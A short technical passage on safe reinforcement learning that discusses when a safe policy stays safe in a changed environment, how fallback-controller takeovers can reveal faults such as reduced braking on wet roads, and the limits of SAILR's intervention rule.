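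Yang, Simão and colleagues prove that a safe policy remains safe in a new environment if the available actions are the same, the safety budget is at least as large, and every new state corresponds to an old one in which each action has the same expected future cost. A robot given a new destination among the same obstacles can meet these conditions, but a car on a wet road does not, because the same braking command now leaves it closer to the lorry.

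Each takeover is a chance to notice such a change. If the car slows at only 4 m/s² on the wet road, the takeover distance at 20 m/s should be 65.4 metres instead of 54.35. But takeovers become rarer as the learner improves, so such a fault can go unnoticed for longer. Regular braking tests on an empty road would find it sooner. In the cooling trials, the controllers alternated daily, so the existing controller was never idle for long.

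Having the base policy take over earlier is enough if it is still safe from further away. If its steering has failed, it may not be safe from any distance, and the system needs another fallback. SAILR's rule would then leave more decisions to the learner, but only after someone had updated the risk estimates, because the old ones describe a working base policy.
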